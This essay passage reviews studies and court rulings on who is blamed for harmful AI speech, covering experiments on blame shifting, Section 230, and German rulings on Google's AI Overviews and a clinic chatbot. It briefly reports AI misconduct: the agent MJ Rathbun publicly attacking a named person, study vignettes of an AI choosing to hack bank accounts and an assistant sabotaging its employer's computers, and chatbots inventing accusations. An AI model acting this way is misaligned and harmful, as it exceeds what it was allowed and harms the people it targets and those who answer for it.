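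When the conversation failed, participants who had used Allo held their partner less responsible and assigned some of the responsibility to the AI. They seemed to regard the AI as having a will of its own only when the conversation went badly. The AI's presence also increased trust between the two people.

In the experiment, people sometimes blamed the software for an awkward conversation. But failing to agree with a stranger is a very mild harm, and a smart reply is only a suggestion that someone has to tap, so the result doesn't show that people would forgive someone whose AI had called them a criminal.

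### What an AI label does to an apology or an attack

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested kind and unkind messages in two studies with 399 people in total. Participants imagined that they and a friend, John, had planned a neighbourhood fair, which other residents then criticised harshly. Each participant read a message in which John either apologised for his part or blamed them. Half of the messages carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

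In the first study, participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers combined the two ratings into a measure called signal validity:

signal validity for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

Suppose a reader rates the likelihood of sending John's apology as 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one. The signal validity is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so the apology is good evidence that John is warm. If she rates both as 4 once she sees the AI label, the signal validity is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50, and the apology is not evidence either way. For a message blaming her, she might give a 4 for a warm person and a 6 for a cold one. The signal validity is then 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40, so the message is mild evidence that John is cold.

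The label moved both averages to 0.50, from 0.75 for apologies and from 0.39 for blaming messages, so neither kind of message was still evidence of John's character. The change for apologies was clear, but the change for blaming messages was not statistically significant on its own.

In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth directly on a seven-point scale, and the researchers added messages in which he thanked the participant or bragged. The AI label lowered his warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he said thank you. With the label, his rating rose from 4.08 to 4.22 when he blamed the participant and from 4.08 to 4.31 when he bragged, but neither rise was significant. The label also made him seem less competent overall. Most participants who explained why he had used AI thought he needed help finding the words or was dealing with a sensitive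 subject, and very few took it as a sign of bad character.

Khadpe and colleagues describe AI as a "dampener" that weakens the effect of both kind and hostile messages, and they think this explains the crumple zone. Their evidence is much better for kind messages than for hostile ones. For hostile messages, they found that the label doesn't make the sender look worse, not that it makes him look better. With only about 30 to 35 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small benefit. John's complaint was also fairly gentle. Even without the label, participants rated him near the middle of the warmth scale, so there wasn't much coldness for the label to reduce.

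An operator who uses an AI to attack someone and then to apologise may therefore still take most of the blame for the attack and get little credit for the apology. By this measure, the AI agent MJ Rathbun's apology for attacking Scott Shambaugh was very weak evidence that its operator was sorry.

### Did the person order it?

John sent his messages himself and only had help with the wording. An AI agent can have much more freedom. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examined how that freedom affects blame. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacked into bank accounts and caused financial losses. They then rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

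| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | User could foresee it | AI could foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 | 51.9 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 | 68.9 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 | 69.3 |

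The user received 37 points less blame when the instruction left out the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference, so a person who wants to escape blame only needs to give a broad instruction and doesn't have to claim that the machine went completely out of control. In Köbis and colleagues' dice experiments, broad instructions produced the most cheating, so the easiest way to get a dishonest result may also be the one that observers forgive most readily.

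An AI deflects much less blame from a user who explicitly asks it for something harmful. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the accounts. The human who obeyed received about 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for the AI that obeyed a human. People apparently think a human can refuse an order but an AI mostly does what its user tells it, which makes an obedient AI a poor scapegoat.

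In another study, participants also read about the AI's developer. In the version with an explicit order to hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with a broad goal, the developer had not done the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses in both versions. Adding the developer hardly affected how they judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, especially in the version with a broad goal, even though they also read that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

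The user again received less blame when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. A user who had only asked for money received 28.2 points of blame, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants were spreading responsibility over more parts. Real agents have many parts, so a truthful technical explanation might make the people in charge seem less responsible, even if nobody intended it to. xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts could have had this effect.

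These results may not carry over to speech, for two reasons. First, almost anyone might ask an AI to "make money," but a request to "get people talking about our rival" already hints at harmful intent, so observers may be less forgiving. Second, the researchers told participants exactly what the user had typed. After a real attack, the audience often has only the operator's account of the instructions, and an operator who gave an explicit order can claim to have set only a broad goal.

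### Where the machine's blame goes in a mock trial

People can blame an AI, but a jury can't find it legally at fault because it isn't a legal person. In November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment on where jurors place that blame when they can't assign it to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

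Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI more often when the company deploying it had also contributed to the harm. The researchers wrote the manuscript and data cases that way, and jurors faulted the AI in about 40% and 37% of those verdicts, respectively. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where the company did not contribute to the harm, the figures were 16% and 10%.

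One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and said the company didn't deserve separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot, but this juror accepted the idea without prompting from a lawyer. Another juror gave the AI a smaller share, reasoning that its deployer was responsible for teaching it not to reveal confidential information.

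Jurors who thought the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, or could feel pain and pleasure, were hardly more likely to blame the AI. Jurors may have blamed it simply because it deleted the files.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the remaining three parties. They define blame leakage as the shift of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript illustrate how differently people reacted:

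| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's entire 15% to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, so the deployer's 40% became 40 / 0.85, or about 47%. Juror C gave the deployer less blame than before and raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law simply deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim could recover $75,000 under Juror C's decision and $90,000 under Juror A's.

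Whether Juror B's answer counts as leakage depends on the measure. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's blame, as an employer does for an employee, so it counts Juror B's increases for the victim and the user. It found leakage in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. The proportional measure counts only increases beyond what scaling up the remaining shares would produce. It found leakage in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%, excluding two in which the juror had given the AI all the blame and there were no other shares to scale up.

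The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards the victim or the user, though some of those 26 jurors may just have changed their minds a little, as people do when they answer a similar question twice. The higher figure is more useful to someone who already believes that companies should be fully responsible for their AI systems, because it shows how often jurors would hold them less than fully responsible.

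Blame leakage works against a user who hopes to avoid blame by using an AI. On the absolute measure, the user's share rose in 48 of the 97 verdicts once jurors could no longer blame the AI. The deployer was more likely to benefit, since it often avoided at least part of the AI's share. But all four cases were about carelessness, so they don't show how jurors would treat someone who deliberately used an AI to spread a lie.

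### When using an AI doesn't reduce blame

Other studies have found that relying on AI does not reduce blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) described a judge who released a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised him. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed the algorithm's advice than when he had decided alone, though the difference was no longer significant in a further study. Many legal scholars had expected judges to be able to deflect blame onto an algorithm.

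Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Those who thought the judge had let the algorithm replace his own judgement blamed him more. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm, so participants weren't reacting only to the technology.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. But they held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. As with Carro and Lagnado's developer, the involvement of another organisation seems to have reduced the responsibility assigned to the public body.

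A Chinese experiment had the opposite result. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) found that 1,098 citizens blamed the government less for administrative errors when an AI had made or assisted in the decision. The two experiments differ in both country and kind of error, so it isn't clear why the results diverged. Discrimination may anger people more than an ordinary mistake, or citizens of the two countries may expect different things from their officials.

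Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, even found that working with an AI can increase how responsible a person is held. In four studies, about 1,800 participants considered stories in which a team handling bank loans did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault.

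Participants who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 7 to 10 more points of responsibility out of 100 when their partner was an AI. When they judged someone else in that position, the difference was 9 to 14 points. The first result is surprising because people usually prefer to avoid responsibility. However, the bank was imaginary and participants had nothing to lose, whereas a real loan officer facing dismissal might be quicker to blame the software. The researchers also didn't register their hypotheses or methods in advance.

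### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Hohenstein and Jung compared conversations with and without AI, and found that participants assigned some of the blame to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and found that participants blamed the AI less. Both findings can be true. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, a die protected the player less than a human partner did, but more than having no go-between. Similarly, an operator might find an AI more useful than no go-between, but less useful than an employee who can take the blame.

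Observers also consider who seemed free to choose. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held the human more responsible because they thought the AI had less autonomy. Whether they thought the AI had a mind did not explain the result. In Carro and Lagnado's broad-goal story, by contrast, the user only asked for money, and the AI came up with the hacking on its own. The judge could have ignored the algorithm, so he still seemed to have made the decision.

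This explains why someone who wants to avoid blame would emphasise how independent an agent was, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A critic could reply by describing what the operator still controlled, which makes the agent look more like a tool someone left running.

A person's role matters as well. Deciding whom to release is a judge's job, and people may be angry if a judge leaves it to a machine, even if the machine does it well. They might feel the same about a head of government whose official account posts an AI-made insult, because speaking for the country is part of the job. Someone who runs an anonymous hobby project has no comparable duty. This is a guess, since none of these studies compared officials with private individuals.

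The way researchers measure blame affects how much an AI appears to reduce the blame people receive. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to divide 100% of the fault, so any fault they gave the AI reduced somebody else's share. Ozer and colleagues let participants blame the judge and the algorithm separately, and they blamed both. The measurement method can't be the whole explanation, because Carro and Lagnado also used separate scales and the user's blame still fell sharply.

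Outside the laboratory, too, blaming an AI doesn't have to mean blaming people less. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that public anger at an AI can help investigators find the people who failed. People who complain that "the system just did it" may be pointing to a lack of transparency that its designers could have avoided. Killoran and Park also warn that institutions can use the same anger to protect themselves by blaming the AI and investigating no further.

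When people blame an AI rather than the person behind it, they can also come to think worse of AIs in general. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about an assistant that deliberately damaged its employer's computers to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of AIs in general afterwards if the assistant was a named AI, but they didn't think worse of humans in general if it was a named human. Some of the anger at a false post might likewise turn into distrust of all AI, which would do little harm to the person who ran the agent but would create difficulties for people who run theirs responsibly.

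### Very few studies test harmful speech

None of these experiments measured how much people blame the operator when an AI writes a public accusation against a named person. John's message was unkind, but he sent it privately to a friend. The fake kidnapping in Nguyen and colleagues' study depends on a false statement, but it harms the person who hears it by frightening and deceiving them, not by ruining anyone's reputation.

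Blame may work differently for accusations than for harms like hacking, because the audience has to decide whether to believe an accusation. Some readers of a hit piece will think its target deserved it, whereas people don't usually think that about a bank when an account is hacked. Those readers may not blame anyone for the piece, whether or not an AI wrote it. For example, some commenters took MJ Rathbun's side.

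The studies also vary what happened but not how the person responsible explains it afterwards. Participants learn from a neutral description that an AI was involved, whereas in real life people often hear it from someone trying to escape blame. The liar's dividend experiments did test what politicians say, but those politicians denied that a real statement was theirs. An operator who says "the agent wrote it without asking me" admits the statement exists and disputes only who is responsible.

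The closest evidence comes from human spokespeople. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting Blame?* (2018), ran a game in which one player divided money and either that player or a spokesperson announced the result. The recipients could then punish either of them. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished an unfair division more often and more heavily if the spokesperson had announced it. Spokespeople were more likely to express regret, while the players who made the decision were more likely to say it was necessary. Recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

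An operator who lets an agent deliver bad news or an apology could provoke the same suspicion. But the recipients in this game already knew that someone had made an unfair decision and who it was, while people who read an AI agent's post may not know either of these things.

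## When are a machine's words legally its operator's own?

Before a court orders someone to retract a statement or pay damages for it, it must first decide whose statement it was. Attribution is separate from fault. A newspaper that prints a false accusation after checking it thoroughly has still made the accusation, even if it owes the target no money.

It was simple to attribute the chatbot's words to the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. But when a machine invents an accusation against a third party, judges have to rely on doctrines developed for human speakers. The person accused could sue a human speaker but can't sue an AI system.

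### Older rules about other people's words

In defamation law, a person publishes a statement by communicating it to at least one person other than its target, whether or not they wrote it. Someone who repeats an accusation is generally liable as if they had made it first, even if they name their source. A campaign that copies a chatbot's false bribery story into a leaflet has therefore published the story, and attributing it to ChatGPT protects the campaign no more than attributing it to a friend would.

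It is less clear whether someone can legally publish words they have never seen, as when a campaign's AI agent posts overnight. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the English High Court held that Google had not published the text in a search result, because software had produced it without human input. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court of Australia held that news companies had published the comments strangers left on their Facebook pages, because the companies had set up the pages and encouraged people to comment. It didn't matter that they hadn't known what the comments would say.

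An agent's operator looks more like the Australian news companies, because the operator opened the account and told the agent to post. The operator's position is arguably worse, because the Facebook comments and Google's search text both came from other people, whom the target could sue.

Agency law makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and a principal liable for statements he authorised. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because a legal agent has to be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

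An employer can argue that an employee was pursuing private aims, and a principal can argue that a spokesperson exceeded her authority, but neither argument makes much sense when the law treats a program as its operator's instrument. But an employer can also be liable for an employee's carelessness without having been careless himself. A program can't be careless in law, so if the claim requires fault, the target has to find it in the operator or another person.

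A principal can also ratify an act by adopting it afterwards with knowledge of the important facts. Strictly, ratification also requires someone who acted on the principal's behalf. Defamation law reaches a similar result without an agent, by treating a person who leaves a statement up as its publisher. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written on the men's room wall of a California tavern that a woman was promiscuous, and added her telephone number. Her husband told the bartender to remove it, but it was still there later that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners had republished it.

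The rule requires knowledge, control and enough time to act, so it applies easily to a machine's post. MJ Rathbun's operator knew of the attack on Scott Shambaugh and could have taken it down. But the rule doesn't cover the readers who saw a post before the operator learned of it.

Criminal law can hold a person responsible for a crime carried out through an innocent agent. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother handed her baby's nurse poison to give the baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a small child gave it to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although she had not planned for the child to give the poison. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that courts could treat an AI system as an innocent agent.

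Courts may not need the comparison, because someone who uses software to send a threat has sent the threat, just as if he had posted a letter. Intent is the bigger obstacle, since the mother meant to kill. A person who tells an agent to threaten a witness has the intent the crime requires, but one who tells it to "get people talking about our rival" probably doesn't. The rule therefore applies much more easily to explicit orders than to vague ones, and Carro and Lagnado's participants assigned blame in the same way.

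### Section 230

In the United States, a company sued over online speech can often raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defence before any of these rules apply. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists the three conditions a Massachusetts court applied. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and another "information content provider" must have provided that information.

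Under Section 230, a site that hosts an agent's blog generally keeps its immunity even after the target complains, so the rule about leaving statements up rarely helps the target against platforms. Section 230 also covers users, so people who merely shared the attack on Shambaugh would normally have been protected.

Immunity then depends on who counts as a content provider, which the statute defines as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a court that applied this definition to LiveRamp, a company accused of selling dossiers on people. The court held that LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for the dossiers, so it could not claim that they were other people's content. In an influential 2008 decision, a federal appeals court held that the website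 Roommates.com had helped to develop its users' profiles by making them answer allegedly discriminatory questions. Under that decision, a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

### Who else could have provided the words?

To use Section 230, a chatbot's deployer has to show that somebody else provided the chatbot's statement. The deployer might argue that it came from the people whose writing trained the model. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people rearrange words and patterns too when they speak, and are still liable for the defamatory statements they put together.

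The deployer could instead argue that the user is responsible. That argument is fairly strong if a user pastes in a false story and asks for a shorter version, but weak if a voter asks whether the mayor's rival is corrupt and the chatbot makes up a bribe, since the voter supplied only the question.

Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* describes the chatbot itself as the information content provider. This can't help the deployer, because a chatbot is neither a person nor a legal entity and so cannot be "another" provider under the statute. Brown also concludes that the company behind the chatbot would seem to have no protection, and reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees.

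In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue that the answer depends on how a system works. A system that finds a web page and quotes it resembles a search engine, whereas one that composes a new accusation is much harder to describe as passing on someone else's information. Many systems do both in a single answer. Henderson and colleagues oppose blanket immunity, but they warn that the distinctions courts draw will affect how companies design their models. If courts protected quotation but not paraphrase, for example, companies might build systems that invent less but repeat other people's lies word for word.

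An agent's operator could try the same defence. The mayoral campaign could say that the developer's model supplied the bribery story, while the developer could say that the campaign supplied it through its instructions. A court can reject both arguments because the definition includes anyone who is partly responsible. The campaign's argument gets stronger the vaguer its instruction was, but it would still have to explain how it played no part in a post that its own agent wrote to achieve the campaign's goal.

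### The American cases so far

According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, lower courts have reached varying conclusions about AI and Section 230. The outcomes depended largely on what the AI did. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), judges of the same court found that using AI to improve or rewrite advertisements might fall outside the protection.

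*Bouck* also shows that a plaintiff may gain little from getting past Section 230. In March 2026 the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the advertisements' text. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court dismissed the case in June anyway because federal securities law overrode the claims. In another March ruling, *Suddeth*, Meta won on Section 230 because the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms amplified content.

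In July, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the outset. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The March ruling in *Bouck* therefore established only that Meta could not end the case by invoking Section 230, not that Meta's AI had written anything unlawful.

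These lawsuits concern AI that edits, sorts or removes what people post. If a company can lose its immunity by helping to write an advertisement, it should also lose it by inventing a whole accusation. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that AI-generated polemics go "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and suggested they would not be protected. A judge's remarks during argument are not legally binding.

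The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The bill's failure doesn't settle what existing law means, because the bill may only have restated that law.

### The Munich ruling against Google

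German courts have gone further in deciding whose words an AI system produces. The most detailed ruling comes from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich (judgment of 28 May 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results.

Two related publishing companies brought the case, one of which runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January, an AI Overview answered that search with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It also contained claims that the business lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection, along with advice not to pay unjustified bills. A second overview six days later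 added a claim about invoices for telephone calls that had never happened.

The overviews had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. Both cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, searches produced a different text, which warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm.

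Google argued that the statements were not its own and that it only displayed other people's information automatically. It said the complaints had not shown an obvious violation, and it cited bad customer reviews in support of some of the claims. It also argued that users could check the links, that they knew not to trust AI blindly, and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

Under German law, a court can order an "interferer" to stop violating someone's rights even if the interferer was not at fault. A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer knowingly contributes to somebody else's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated search engines as indirect interferers, which had to act only once someone alerted them to an obvious violation. Google wanted its overviews treated the same way.

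The Munich judges refused because the overviews did more than list results. They answered the question under headings that appeared in none of the sources, and they contained advice and, above all, claims found on no linked page. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it had introduced the AI, had offered it to the public, and was the only one who could influence its algorithms.

The Munich judges also explained why the earlier decisions did not apply. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, and people could hardly use the internet without one. But people can search well without AI Overviews, and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting their authors. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but generally only after Google learned of a possible violation.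 The Munich judges considered that case different because an overview answers a question rather than suggesting one.

The judges' best argument for holding Google directly liable was that the law itself would otherwise create a responsibility gap. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the target of a damaging falsehood that took some investigation to disprove would have no adequate remedy against anyone.

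The judges accepted that readers could check the links, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. German courts already protect people against misleading newspaper headlines, even when the article corrects the impression. An overview can likewise be understood on its own, and these overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. A prominent warning might weaken part of this reasoning, but probably not the basic rule that a speaker stays liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it.

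The judges left open whether a company must check a generated statement before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained twice, but they rejected the idea that Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers lost on two points, one because they hadn't disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and the other because the statement they complained of did not appear in either overview. They won a preliminary injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but not damages. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), and no appeal decision appears to have followed by early December.

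### Do other German courts agree?

Other German courts had been moving in the same direction. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Later that month a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights, which protects reputation, to a claim that a chatbot had made up. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees these rulings and the Munich one as different branches of law converging.

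The Higher Regional Court of Hamm went furthest in answering the excuse that the machine acted by itself. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a beauty clinic whose two directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick und Dr. Nick". In April 2025 the clinic's chatbot falsely told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked what specialist title they held, it gave one that doesn't exist.

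The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. An outside firm had built it and, according to the clinic, trained it only on accurate material. The judges replied that the chatbot was a technical means of communicating with customers, not a third party. The clinic had decided to use it and could limit what it did. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges took this as proof that the clinic controlled the chatbot.

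This reasoning would apply to many operators of AI agents, since they too choose the system and write its instructions. But an operator's ability to block one word after a complaint is weaker evidence that it controls everything the system might say. The judges left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

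On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of AI Overviews. A perfume company had objected to summaries that named its trademarks alongside cheaper imitations. The Berlin court held that Google had only created a new format for search results. In its view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is summarising other people's pages, and Google neither adopts nor steers the content.

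The results of the two rulings are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The Berlin judges had to decide whether Google was using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether it made a statement. The summaries in the Berlin case also reflected comparisons that existed on other websites, whereas the accusations in Munich existed nowhere else. But the courts described Google's role differently, and both descriptions are partly true. The Munich judges stressed Google's control over its algorithms, while the Berlin judges found that what other people had published determined the summaries' content.

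The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds the Berlin approach arguably more realistic, because the summaries respond to users' questions and draw on outside sources. It warns that wider liability could lead companies to suppress too much. That concern is reasonable for accurate summaries of disputed pages but less persuasive for invented accusations, because suppressing those withholds no information that came from a source.

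### Claiming free speech without being the speaker

A company may want free-speech law to protect its chatbot's output as speech, without that output counting as the company's own speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised this problem in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to its chatbots, which play fictional characters.

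The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words. This let it seek protection without presenting the words as its own. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to films and video games but, in her view, had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision.

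Relying on the audience's rights has some basis. The US Supreme Court has protected a bookseller who wrote none of his books, and readers have an interest in what a chatbot can tell them. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the rights of AI companies and their users can protect the output even though the program has no rights itself. But someone libeled in a book can sue its author. If a chatbot's deployer counts only as a bookseller, there may be no author to sue.

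Free-speech protection doesn't remove liability. Newspapers have First Amendment rights and still pay damages for some libels. An AI company can therefore consistently say that its chatbot's output is protected speech and that the company is legally responsible for it. The company would have a harder time claiming that the output is both its own expression under the First Amendment and another provider's information under Section 230.

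In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The case arose after a ten-year-old girl died imitating a video that the app had recommended to her. The court relied on a recent Supreme Court opinion, which suggested that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be its own expression. One objection is that Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that make editorial choices about other people's posts. That objection is serious when the videos come from users, but it does little to help a company whose chatbot wrote the words.

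The Munich judges also had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the target's reputation, as German law requires. They accepted that Google could in principle rely on that freedom, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the overview and it did not express anyone's conviction. So Google was responsible for an opinion that nobody at Google held. A company that sells answers can be responsible for them without believing them, just as a newspaper can be responsible for a columnist's accusation that its owner doubts.

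### Answering for the system

The target of a harmful statement can also sue over the decision to run a system likely to produce it, leaving aside whose statement it was. Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The Massachusetts court that Crowell & Moring discuss likewise refused to let Section 230 block claims that Instagram's design features injure children.

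Such claims can succeed even if no court settles who the speaker was. They can also be brought against a developer that never published the statement, and they focus on decisions people made, such as skipping tests or letting an agent post without review. Similarly, the dog owner in Garcia-Godinez's example pays for the damage without being the author of the bite.

But this kind of responsibility is less suited to someone whose reputation has been damaged. The mayor's rival would have to show a fault in the agent or in how the campaign ran it, which may require records that only the campaign and its suppliers have. A careful operator might win even though the accusation was false. Even if the rival wins, the court may find that the campaign supervised its software badly without finding that the rival never took a bribe.

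The beauty clinic in the Hamm case admitted that its chatbot's answers were wrong, called them a regrettable technical oversight and had the chatbot reprogrammed. But it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, and argued in court that the answers weren't its own conduct. The judges found primarily that the clinic had misled its customers itself. They also held, as a secondary point, that it could reasonably have prevented the false answers before the chatbot went online.

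## Is not knowing what the machine would say a defence?

A court may treat a machine's false accusation as the company's or operator's own statement and still award the target no damages. The Munich court could order Google to stop making false statements without finding it at fault, but American defamation plaintiffs usually sue for money and generally have to prove fault to get it. A defendant who never saw the accusation before it went out can argue that it was not at fault.

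### Negligence and actual malice

How much fault a target must prove depends on who the target is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care over the statement's truth than a reasonable publisher would. A public official or public figure has to prove actual malice, which the US Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice doesn't require ill will. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Court wanted to protect people who criticise officials from being ruined by an honest mistake.

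Negligence is fairly easy to apply to a machine, because a court can examine how a company built, tested and supervised it. Actual malice depends on what somebody thought about a particular statement. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. When a newspaper prints a false bribery story, the target can question the reporter who wrote it and the editor who approved it. But nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does, so nobody there has believed or doubted it.

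The company's engineers know that the model sometimes invents things. Suppose it invents a crime in one of every 1,000 answers about real people. An engineer who knows this would still expect any given answer to contain no invented crime. Similarly, an editor can know the paper will print some errors this year without doubting any story in today's edition.

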